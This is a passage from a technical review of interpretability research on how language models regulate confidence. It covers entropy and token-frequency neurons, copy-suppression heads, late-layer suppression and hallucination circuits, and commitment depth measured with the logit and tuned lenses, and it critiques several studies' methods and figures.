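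They also tested whether the induction heads cause this response. Attention heads often attend to the first token when they are inactive, so the researchers forced the strongest induction head to attend only to that token. Neuron 2378's average activation dropped from about 9 to about 4. But when they replaced the head's output with its average output over repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. This average doesn't identify the next token, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating.

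Another neuron, 2870, fires strongly only at the start of a repetition. This makes sense when "Mr. Smith" appears in a text and "Mr." appears again later, because a different name could follow.

In these cases, the heads that copy a token push the prediction towards it, while a neuron that favours no token limits how peaked the output becomes. Counting how many logit contributions agree would miss this limit.

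### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which change particular logits, but in the same pattern whatever the prompt. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its base rate (how often it occurs in ordinary text). Base rates are a sensible fallback when a model is uncertain. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, the output's entropy had a correlation of −0.63 with its KL divergence from the base rates, so less confident predictions tended to be closer to the base rates.

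To find these neurons, the researchers converted the base rates into a direction in logit space:

$$v_i = \ln p_i^{\text{freq}} - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V} \ln p_j^{\text{freq}}$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, then restored the logits' original component along $v$. If this undid much of the change in loss, the neuron had been acting through token frequency. Several neurons in Pythia 410M passed this test, and their effects on the distance from the base rates were comparable to those of some entropy neurons.

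Pythia on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so neuron 417 brings the output closer to the base rates by suppressing them. Whether a neuron raises or lowers confidence can depend on the text. Neuron 417 tends to lower the model's confidence on ordinary text, but capping it on repeated passages made the output less confident, so it had been raising confidence there.

In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons moved the output relative to the base rates even more than token frequency neurons did. LayerNorm's offset may explain this. It adds a fixed bonus to each token's logit, and the replication of the Jacobian lens found that in GPT-2 this bonus correlates with how common the token is. When the residual stream's norm grows, the part of each logit that depends on the prompt shrinks but the bonus doesn't, so the output moves towards common tokens as it flattens.

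### What later studies confirm and dispute

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, they should stop working in a model that divides by a fixed number. Baroni and colleagues tested this with their GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest entropy neurons with its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

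The altered model was also more confident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first calibration error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues rightly doubt that the lost neurons explain all of this. They had replaced the normalisation in every layer and fine-tuned the whole model, which changed much else. Ordinary fine-tuning that kept LayerNorm also weakened the neurons.

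Three of 10,000 text samples contained characters or combinations missing from the fine-tuning data. On some tokens in these samples, the loss of GPT-2 XL, the largest model tested without LayerNorm, reached 5 million because its margins had no ceiling. No normalised GPT-2 could produce a loss anywhere near that. On text without such characters, removing LayerNorm raised the average loss of the four GPT-2 models by only 0.03 to 0.10, so rescaling matters most for rare, extreme errors.

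Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons affect which answer a model gives. They used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and replaced the neurons' activations with their averages. In Phi-1.5, they did this to 12 neurons, less than 0.2% of those in the last layer. When the model had originally given neither the learned answer nor the context's answer, 2.5% of prompts switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. When it had originally given the learned answer, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

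Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent across models, but very few answers change. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the entropy neurons had a larger effect on the source of the answer than about 91% to 93% of random sets of neurons, which isn't strong evidence.

Rescaling also can't easily explain these switches, because the models always output their top token, and dividing every logit by the same number can't change which token that is. The switches must come mostly from the small part of the neurons' output that directly affects the logits through the unembedding, or from LayerNorm's offset in models that have one, so they are weak evidence about how the neurons regulate confidence.

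The same study found that entropy neurons don't always have long output vectors. In Llama-3-8B, their output vectors were shorter than those of other neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) may therefore have missed some entropy neurons when it compared base models with versions that had received further training, for example to follow instructions. It considered only the 25% of neurons with the longest output vectors, then picked the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The base and post-trained models shared most of these neurons, with similar weights, and the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the models' different confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because the same neuron with the same weights could fire much more often after training, which would change the output's confidence.

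In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked calibration across the layers of several open models and concluded that the whole network shapes it, not just the final projection. This is compatible with entropy neurons having a real effect, and Stolfo and colleagues expected other components to regulate confidence too.

### How much can a late layer change the scale?

How much a contribution rescales the logits depends on its length relative to the stream it is added to. If the stream has length 1 and the contribution has length $q$ and cosine similarity $c$ with the stream, the new length is $\sqrt{1 + 2qc + q^2}$. The table shows the effect of an unreadable contribution at right angles to the stream ($c = 0$), again starting from a margin of 4 between two tokens.

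| Length relative to the stream | Increase in the stream's length | New margin | Probability of the favoured token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 3.98 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 3.58 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 41.4% | 2.83 | 0.944 |
| 1.73 | 100% | 2.00 | 0.881 |

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured these relative lengths in Llama 3.1 70B. The lengths stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention blocks, and grew again only in the last few layers. They decline partly because the stream gets longer as layers add to it, while every block receives a normalised input and so, at the start of training, writes a vector of about the same expected length. Later layers could learn larger weights to compensate, but weight decay discourages this.

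Most layers in the second half should therefore be able to change confidence only slightly by adding a contribution at right angles to the stream. They can change it more if the stream already has a large unreadable part. A contribution of relative length 0.1 along that part could lengthen the stream by almost 10%, which would lower a margin of 4 to about 3.6. The same contribution in the opposite direction could raise the margin to about 4.4.

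A small contribution can still change confidence considerably if it lies along a direction the unembedding uses. Suppose a stream of length 100 has a component of only 10 along $w$, which gives a margin of 4. A contribution of length 5 along $w$ raises the component by half but lengthens the stream by only 0.6%, so the margin rises to 5.96. Small late contributions are therefore better suited to supporting particular tokens than to rescaling all the logits.

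Csordás and colleagues found results consistent with this when they skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed later layers' outputs, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. They infer that layers in the second half refine the output distribution largely independently of one another. If so, a late layer rarely adds support for a token just because another late layer did, although they may all rely on the same evidence from the first half.

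These measurements come from ten grade-school maths problems, though the main results also hold for other Llama and Qwen models. Length is also a crude measure, since a few outlier dimensions can dominate it, as Belrose and colleagues saw in Pythia. The renewed growth in the last few layers is most interesting for confidence, because entropy neurons in the last layer could use it to rescale the logits. But the lengths alone don't show how much of that growth lies in directions that the unembedding maps to near zero.

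## Which components work against the leading token?

Entropy neurons flatten the predicted distribution without favouring any token. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks can flatten it more directly, by lowering the logit of whichever token is leading.

### Agreement in factual recall

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They call the computation additive because several components each raise the right answer's logit relative to the vocabulary average, but differ in which other tokens they favour. Their sum favours the right answer even if no single component ranks it first.

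They found these components by extending direct logit attribution to split each head's share of the logit among the positions it attends to. In a subject head, the subject ("The Colosseum") supplies more than ten times as much of the right answer's logit as the relation ("is in the country of"). In a relation head the ratio is reversed, and mixed heads fall in between. Subject heads raise the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, while relation heads raise those of countries in general, such as Italy and Spain. Feed-forward blocks also raise the logits of many answers that fit the relation.

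Some invented logits show why this works:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

The subject head separates Italy from Spain, and the relation head separates Italy from Rome. Their effects are not redundant, since either head alone would leave Italy tied with another token at 0.468.

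Agreement of this kind doesn't count the same evidence twice if the heads use different parts of the prompt. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by patching the strongest relation heads. Performance did not fall on average, so those heads seem not to depend on the subject, even indirectly. Mixed heads are harder to separate, because information about the subject has already spread to the relation's positions by the time the heads read them.

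However, the heads can support different tokens. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds support for "basketball", which the relation heads have to outweigh. The study included only facts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, so it provides little evidence about how the components combine when the model is wrong.

### Heads that oppose copying

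In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Some late attention heads copy "Mary" into the prediction. Others, which they called negative name mover heads, attend to the same name but lower its logit. It wasn't obvious why training would produce heads that work against the right answer.

Callum McDougall and colleagues offered an explanation in 2023, which they called copy suppression. It works like this:

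1. Earlier layers raise the logit of a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The suppressing head matches this developing prediction against earlier positions and attends to the place where the token appeared.
3. It then writes a vector that lowers the same token's logit.

The head lowers a copied token's logit most when earlier layers strongly predict that token. McDougall and colleagues interpreted this as a correction for overconfident copying.

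Copy suppression also helps explain self-repair, in which later components offset the removal of an earlier one. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to Mary's margin over John, and a suppressing head subtracts 40% of that, leaving a margin of 1.8. Removing the copying head also removes the suppression, so the margin falls by 1.8 instead of 3. If another head adds 1 in response, the margin falls by only 0.8. McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation in their ablations of Chinchilla.

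The effect of removing a component can therefore understate what it contributes. In the example without the extra head, removing the copying head lowers the margin by only 1.8, although its direct effect is 3. The effects of separate removals also don't add up to the total margin. Removing the suppressing head raises the margin by 1.2, so the two changes sum to −0.6, even though the two heads together supply the entire margin.

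The work on negative heads used GPT-2 Small, from 2019, but Jantsch and colleagues found signs of similar opposition in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same kind of sentence. Their method starts from the right name's row of the unembedding and works backwards through the network to score every attention head and neuron. They then zeroed all the heads and neurons and restored them in order, starting with those that most favoured the right name. The name's probability rose above 140% of its value in the intact model, then fell as the opposing components were restored. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the intact model must have given the right name a probability below about 0.71 on at least some prompts.

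Zeroing most of a network's parts takes it far from normal operation, so the 140% figure isn't a good estimate of how much the opposing components take away. There is stronger evidence that these components exist. Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads on 200 prompts, and for every head with a substantial effect, the two methods agreed on its direction.

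Scoring a single logit misses components that help the correct name by lowering a rival's logit. Scoring the difference between the two names' logits would detect them. Some researchers give the negative name mover heads as an example of suppression that a single logit misses, but these heads lower the correct name's own logit, so they should get a negative score.

### Correcting overconfidence or losing the answer

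A component that opposes the leading token may prevent overconfidence, or it may make the model miss a right answer. As with entropy neurons, the benefit depends on how often the leading token is wrong. In the example above, the suppressing head lowers Mary's probability from 0.953 to 0.858, which reduces the average loss if copying is wrong more than 8.7% of the time. If copying is wrong 10% of the time, the head helps on average, even though it lowers the probability of the right answer in nine cases out of ten.

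Cases where a component lowers the right answer's score are therefore weak evidence that it harms the model's overall performance. A better test is to replace the component's output with its average output on ordinary text, then run the model on both prompts it previously got right and prompts it got wrong.

| After removing the component | If it corrects overconfidence | If it hides right answers |
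|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Same or lower | Higher |
| Average loss | Higher | Lower |
| Probability of confident mistakes | Higher | Lower |

Removing other components of similar size would show whether the effect is specific to this one. Stolfo and colleagues tested neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small in much the same way, and the result favoured the correction explanation. Three studies from 2026 describe opposition in other settings, using methods that resemble this test to varying degrees.

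### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that late layers suppress correct answers. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time, and most models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly regardless of the word.

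The models nevertheless held information about the count. Datta and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the count from the residual stream at each layer. At most layers, probes reading a word's last token were right over 80% of the time on words they had not seen in training. This was also true for prompts that the models answered wrongly. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Some of the information therefore fails to reach this position, and no late layer can be the cause.

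Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers per model and tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the right one. This gap widened in the late layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward block in the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, and the attention and feed-forward blocks in the last layer added 9 and 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late widening came from the last feed-forward block, which added about 7.5 points. They call these blocks a negative circuit that suppresses the right answer.

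However, this measure would probably rise even without any suppression. The test used only wrong answers, so the model's answer must end up more probable than the right count, and the gap between them starts near zero if early readings give both little probability. For example, if the right count rises from 0.01 to 0.30 while the model's answer rises from 0.01 to 0.50, the gap widens by 20 percentage points even though the right count has become thirty times as likely. Tracking the right count's own probability, on right answers as well as wrong ones, would avoid this problem.

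The probes don't settle the question either, because the count could be present throughout without ever having been a serious candidate for the next token. A probe can learn whichever direction in the residual stream encodes the count, whereas the logit lens uses only the directions that the unembedding reads.

Activation patching gives some separate support. When the researchers copied the output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from one prompt into another, the prediction consistently moved away from the first prompt's correct count. The shift was about 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. But they ran this test only on prompts where the model already preferred the right count, so it doesn't show that the head causes the wrong answers.

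A more ordinary explanation is that the count doesn't reach the prediction position in a usable form, so the late blocks supply a guess rather than overrule an answer. Most letters in a word appear only once, which makes 1 a sensible guess, and Datta and colleagues attribute Qwen's tendency to answer 1 to a preference for low counts learned from ordinary text.

Removing those blocks could distinguish the two explanations, but the study doesn't do this. If the last feed-forward block suppresses the right count, replacing its output with an average should raise accuracy well above 33%. If it supplies a guess, the predicted probabilities should become more even while accuracy stays near chance. The larger and instruction-tuned models had similar readings, which makes the observation more general but doesn't favor either explanation.

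### Contradictory biographies

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, deliberately created a conflict by training models on contradictory facts. They further trained GPT2-XL, the 48-layer model from the original logit lens post, on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of them had two biographies with different universities or employers. Niels Cavalli, for example, attended the "University of Ukopnwm" in one and the "University of Ohfgrgr" in the other. A second copy of GPT2-XL, the clean model, was trained on only one biography per person.

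The prompts stopped just before the disputed name, whose first token differed between the two versions. Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the entropy in both models at layers 21 to 47. Average entropy fell together in both models until layer 40. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the clean model but rose towards 1 in the model with contradictory training. If they measured entropy in bits, an even split between two names would give 1. Qwen3-4B, OPT-2.7B and Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar overall pattern.

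They conclude that the model commits to a prediction early and encounters the conflicting knowledge only in its last layers. The entropy readings don't fully support this, because entropy doesn't show which token was leading before layer 40. It could have been one of the two names or another token. Their breakdown by component also shows attention blocks contributing to the two names from about layer 21 onwards, so the competition may begin well before it appears in the entropy.

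The paper's printed formula for a lens reading also leaves out the final normalisation. If the code does the same, some of the fall in entropy could reflect growth in the residual stream's norm. But that would affect both models, so it wouldn't easily explain why they diverge.

The late rise in entropy makes the model better calibrated. The training data support both names, so the model should split its probability between them rather than be certain of either.

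Pham and colleagues also tested which attention heads decide between the names. They used direct logit attribution to find the 30 heads that most favoured each name, then zeroed the 30 that favoured the model's answer. They repeated the test after leaving out heads that strongly favoured both names. The table shows how often the model switched to the other biography's name.

| Model | All 30 heads | Only heads favouring one name |
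|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 84.0% |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 81.7% |

In three of the four models, removing fewer heads had a much larger effect. A head that raises both names' logits equally does not directly affect the choice between them. But it may still help the model produce one of the two names, and zeroing it could make an unrelated token the top prediction.

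The separation was less clean for real facts. On DynamicQA, a dataset that includes disputed and changing facts, zeroing the heads that favoured only one answer switched the output in 20% to 51% of cases. Fewer heads favoured a single answer there, possibly because both answers had appeared in many contexts during the original training. The interventions covered only attention heads, so they don't show how much the feed-forward blocks contribute.

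These experiments show that different components can support competing answers, and that removing the support for one answer often makes the model choose the other. But neither invented university is the right answer, so the experiments can't show whether components that work against the leading token correct mistakes or cause them.

### Objects that aren't in the picture

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies five models that take both images and text and have 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were asked whether an object was in a picture, so each question had a right answer. The difficult questions named an absent object that often appears alongside the objects shown. A hallucination here means answering "yes" to such a question.

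To find the blocks involved, they did the following:

1. Run the model normally on an image and a question.
2. Run it again with enough noise added to the image's vectors to reduce accuracy to chance.
3. Restore one attention or feed-forward block's output from the normal run, and measure the change in the right answer's logit margin over the wrong one.
4. Compare this change between questions the model originally answered correctly and ones on which it hallucinated.

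Liu and colleagues call the blocks with a higher effect on correct answers the grounding pathway, and those with a higher effect on hallucinations the hallucination pathway. Between 26 and 48 blocks per model passed their statistical thresholds.

They then used the logit lens on 200 questions per model to check these labels. The table shows how much a layer in each pathway changed the right answer's margin on average.

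| Model | Correct answers: grounding | Correct answers: hallucination | Hallucinations: grounding | Hallucinations: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.62 | −0.68 | −0.79 | +0.46 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | +0.33 | +0.01 | −0.35 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.14 | −0.29 | +0.23 | +0.29 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.93 | −1.00 | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.31 | −0.06 | −0.22 | +0.05 |

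In every model except Llama-3.2, the two groups shifted the margin in opposite directions on hallucinations, and the directions reversed on correct answers, though the hallucination layers in LLaVA had almost no effect on correct answers. Liu and colleagues infer that, during a hallucination, the grounding blocks stop reflecting the image and instead reflect the model's expectations from language.

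In those four models, the grounding layers push towards whatever answer the model gives, right or wrong, and the hallucination layers mostly push against it. When the model hallucinates, the hallucination layers on average support the right answer, despite their name. Some of this pattern follows from sorting the questions by outcome, since the changes across all layers must lead to a positive margin when the model is right and a negative one when it is wrong.

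Liu and colleagues also argue that blocks in the same pathway largely carry the same information. On average, restoring a whole pathway had an effect only 32% as large as the sum of the sizes of its blocks' separate effects. But this comparison ignores the direction of each effect. If one block adds 3 to the margin and another subtracts 2, their joint effect is 1, or 20% of the summed sizes, even though neither block repeats the other. Since each pathway had blocks with both positive and negative effects, the 32% probably reflects cancellation as well as repetition.

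Unlike the letter-counting study, this one tested the effect of weakening the suspect blocks. Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the hallucination pathway by 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the model. In LLaVA, they scaled down only the ten strongest blocks. Hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, while overall accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. Scaling down randomly chosen blocks in three of the models increased the hallucination rate by an average of 3 points, so the choice of blocks matters.

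However, reducing these blocks' influence didn't raise overall accuracy in any of the five models, as it should have if the blocks had been hiding right answers. Llama-3.2 answered "yes" to 4.4% of questions about absent objects, down from 18.4%, but its overall accuracy went from 84.8% to 84.6%. If half of the test questions were about objects that were present, as in the set used to choose the settings, its accuracy on those questions must have fallen from 88.0% to 73.6%. The same calculation for InternVL3-8B gives a drop from 92.4% to 78.4%.

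The intervention therefore seems to have made these models answer "no" more often, without making them better at telling present objects from absent ones. Liu and colleagues argue against a shared bias towards "yes" because zeroing the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance and left different models with different default answers. This result is good evidence that the grounding blocks carry information the models need, but it doesn't show that the hallucination blocks do more than shift the balance between "yes" and "no".

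## At what depth does confidence settle, and do wrong answers settle differently?

Late components can still lower a leading token's score, so the token on top halfway through the network may not be the one the model outputs. Commitment depth is the earliest layer from which the reading's top token stays the same as the final one. If $q_l$ is the reading after layer $l$ of $L$, then

$$l^* = \min\{\,l : \arg\max q_k = \arg\max q_L \ \text{ for every } k \ge l\,\}$$

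where argmax picks out the most probable token. Some papers use the name prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues coined in 2021 as a measure of how hard an image is for a classifier. To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers usually divide $l^*$ by $L$.

### When a prediction counts as settled

The readings below come from an invented model with eight layers and three tokens.

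| Layer | Paris | Lyon | Rome | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

Paris first leads at layer 2, but Lyon then overtakes it. Paris leads for good only from layer 5, so the prediction's commitment depth is 5. The entropy first drops below 1 bit at layer 3, when Lyon leads, but stays below that only from layer 7. We could therefore say the prediction settles at layer 2, 3, 5 or 7, depending on how we define settling.

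Commitment depth depends only on the ranking. At layer 5 Paris has a probability of only 0.42, and it gains most of its final confidence two layers later. The measure is also sensitive to small changes. If Lyon had ranked even slightly above Paris again at layer 6, the commitment depth would be 7.

### Multiple-choice answers

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for a single layer at which a model chooses its answer to a multiple-choice question. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. At each layer they used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters and ignored the rest of the vocabulary. If $\bar\rho_l$ is the average rank, over a dataset, of the letter that the model finally chooses, the hard decision layer is the one where this rank improves most:

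$$l_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_l\,\big(\bar\rho_{l-1} - \bar\rho_l\big)$$

(The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would find the layer where the rank worsens most.)

The hard decision layer was layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B, or 56% to 80% of the way through. Within each model, it was the same for every dataset except SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where it came five layers later in Llama and one layer later in Granite. Accuracy changed most sharply in Qwen. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen's accuracy was 0.26 before the hard decision layer, close to guessing, then 0.87 after it and 0.86 at the end.

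The other models settled on an answer less abruptly. On the MMLU-Pro dataset, the letter Llama finally chose had an average rank of 1.97 at the hard decision layer. Since no letter can rank lower than fourth, another letter must have ranked first on at least 32% of the questions. The hard decision layer therefore describes a dataset's average, and many individual answers settle later. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest saving computation by removing the layers after the hard decision layer. Judging by their own readings, this would lower Llama's accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points on three of the four datasets.

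Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama, or offering three or five options instead of four, barely moved the location. Changing the option labels mattered more. With Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy after the hard decision layer was 0.57, compared with 0.70 for letters, though its final accuracy was slightly higher (0.77 compared with 0.72). The later layers therefore improved accuracy much more when the labels were less familiar.

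If the model's final token is one of the answer letters, ranking only those letters can make commitment look earlier than ranking the whole vocabulary would, but never later. For example, if "B" leads the whole vocabulary from layer 25 on, it also leads the other letters from then on. But it may have led them since layer 18, while a word such as "the" still ranked above every answer letter.

### Do wrong answers take longer?

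An early comparison came in December 2024 from Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*. They asked GPT-2 XL for the last word of 330 English idioms and tracked a quantity called residual cross-entropy:

$$-\ln q_l(\hat y)$$

where $\hat y$ is the token that the model finally ranks first. It falls towards zero as the reading becomes certain of that token. The values for wrong answers were visibly separate from those for right ones, and Brothers and colleagues concluded that the speed at which a prediction converges reflects the model's uncertainty.

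However, the two sets of curves end at different heights. At the last layer, the average was 0.43 nats for right answers and 1.91 for wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15. A curve that ends higher can lie above the other for many layers even if both drop at the same depth. The study's best-known figure, an AUROC of 0.92 for telling right answers from wrong ones, uses only the last layer, so it measures ordinary output confidence. Many of the prompts were also a single common word, which almost anything could follow.

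Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, compared the depth at which confidence settles for right and wrong answers. They gave multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets to five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, read each layer with the tuned lens, and applied softmax to the answer letters alone. They averaged the probability of the model's final answer at each layer, separately for right and wrong answers. Both averages jumped at about the same layers, but after the jump the average was consistently lower for wrong answers.

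They also computed the correlation between being wrong and commitment depth for every model-dataset pair. According to the paper, 97% of these correlations are positive and 80% are below 0.300, but in its table, 81 of the 85 are positive (95%) and 58 are below 0.300 (68%). The largest is 0.484. Models tend to commit later to wrong answers, but even a correlation of 0.3 means depth accounts for only 9% of the variation in correctness.

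In the smaller models, the difference in depth between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets where the model was more accurate. This trend was statistically significant in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct and fell just short of significance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Kim and colleagues take it as preliminary evidence that more capable models adapt their processing to uncertainty. But the two larger models showed no significant trend, which counts against this idea.

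Lucky guesses are a simpler possible explanation. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest from four options. If it scores 40%, it knows 20% of the answers and guesses another 20% correctly, so half of its right answers are guesses, as all of its wrong ones are. If it scores 85%, only about 6% of its right answers are guesses. Even if the model always committed to known answers at an earlier layer than to guesses, the difference between right and wrong answers would be hard to see at a score of 40%.

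### Confident mistakes

Wrong answers are on average less confident than right ones, so comparing all answers mixes the effects of correctness and confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared only confident answers. They asked 22,267 trivia questions and kept completions whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Among wrong answers, they kept only those the model repeated when sampled again. They then applied the logit lens to the first answer token in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each group had 500 answers, except for wrong answers from the base models, which were rare (97 for Mistral and 50 for Qwen).

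| Model | Layers | Mean commitment depth, wrong answers | Mean commitment depth, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 32 | 27.94 (87.3%) | 27.19 (85.0%) |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 28.36 (88.6%) | 27.26 (85.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 32.12 (89.2%) | 31.59 (87.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 36 | 35.34 (98.2%) | 35.35 (98.2%) |

The average commitment depths are all at 85% of the network's depth or later, and right and wrong answers follow largely overlapping paths until then. The instruction-tuned Mistral committed to wrong answers about one layer later than to right ones, and using this difference to detect wrong answers gave an AUROC of 0.608. The instruction-tuned Qwen showed no difference, and the AUROC was 0.499. The entropy of the final output did better in both models, at 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen, even though every answer had already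 passed the same confidence threshold.

Confident mistakes are much more common after instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues found an increase in all five pairs of models they tested, but its size is uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, the paper's main comparison shows the number of confident mistakes rising from 50 to 1,768, while another table covering the same 22,267 questions shows it rising from 92 to 924.

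The researchers' evidence supports the claim that the logit lens's top token gives little warning of a confident hallucination, but not their broader conclusion that there is no early warning inside the network. Linear probes they trained on the stream of Mistral models could already separate right from wrong answers at layer 16 with an AUROC of at least 0.75. The base and instruction-tuned models also differed by 2.72 standard deviations in the entropy of their readings at layer 16, although their average commitment depths in Mistral were less than half a layer apart.

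The late commitment also doesn't show that the right answer was a close rival until the end. When the instruction-tuned Mistral was confidently wrong, the first token of the right answer typically ranked 42nd for obscure facts and sixth for better-known ones. Huang and colleagues call this suppression, but, as with letter counting, the right answer may never have been a candidate.

They also report that the margin between the top two tokens stayed below 0.3 until layer 26 in Mistral, then rose past 4 within three layers. This result depends on the final normalisation, which the main text applies and a formula in the appendix leaves out. Without it, margins would grow wherever the residual stream gets longer. The commitment depths are less sensitive to this, because rescaling the logits doesn't change their order. (Leaving out the normalisation's learned gain could still change it.)

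### Why the measured depths differ

| Study | Models | Task | Lens | Answers included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brothers and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Completing idioms | Logit lens, whole vocabulary | All | Wrong answers end less confident |
| Kim and colleagues | Five, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Multiple choice | Tuned lens, answer letters | All | Wrong answers commit slightly later |
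| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Four, 2 to 8 billion parameters | Multiple choice | Logit lens, answer letters | All, without separating right from wrong | Biggest improvement in rank at 56% to 80% of depth |
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B | Trivia with free answers | Logit lens, whole vocabulary | Probability of at least 0.95 | Average commitment at 85% to 98% of depth, with little difference between right and wrong |

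Two of these studies used the logit lens on the same model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Its hard decision layer on multiple-choice questions was at 63% of its depth, while its confident trivia answers committed at 85% to 89%. The model and the type of lens can't explain this difference, but the studies also used different tasks, ranked different sets of tokens, and measured different events (the biggest change in an average or the last change in each answer). Measuring commitment depth on the same multiple-choice questions twice, once ranking only the answer letters and once ranking the whole vocabulary, would show how much the restriction to letters contributes.

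Errors in the lens can also make uncertain answers appear to commit later. Suppose a 32-layer model settles on an answer at layer 20 and keeps the same margin over its only rival from then on. At each of layers 20 to 31, the lens's reading of this margin is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the true margin is 3, there is a 98% chance that all twelve readings put the model's answer on top, which gives the correct commitment depth. If the margin is 0.5, each reading has a 31% chance of putting the rival on top, and the chance that all twelve are correct is only about 1%. The uncertain answer will nearly always seem to commit late, even though the model settled on both answers at the same layer.

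Errors at neighbouring layers are probably similar in a real model, which would weaken this effect. The model's own late contributions have a similar influence, since even a small contribution can reverse a small margin. Both effects would produce the weak positive correlations that Kim and colleagues found, because wrong answers usually have smaller margins. Selecting only confident answers removes most small margins, and therefore most of the difference in depth.

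The selection doesn't make the two groups equally confident, though. The threshold of 0.95 applies to the average probability of an answer's tokens, so an answer whose first token has a probability of 0.86 can pass if two near-certain tokens follow. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the first token's average probability was 0.948 for wrong answers and 0.971 for right ones. This gap could explain some of the remaining one-layer difference, but Qwen had an equally large gap in confidence and no difference in depth. Matching right and wrong answers by their final margin would be a better test.

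### How calibration changes with depth

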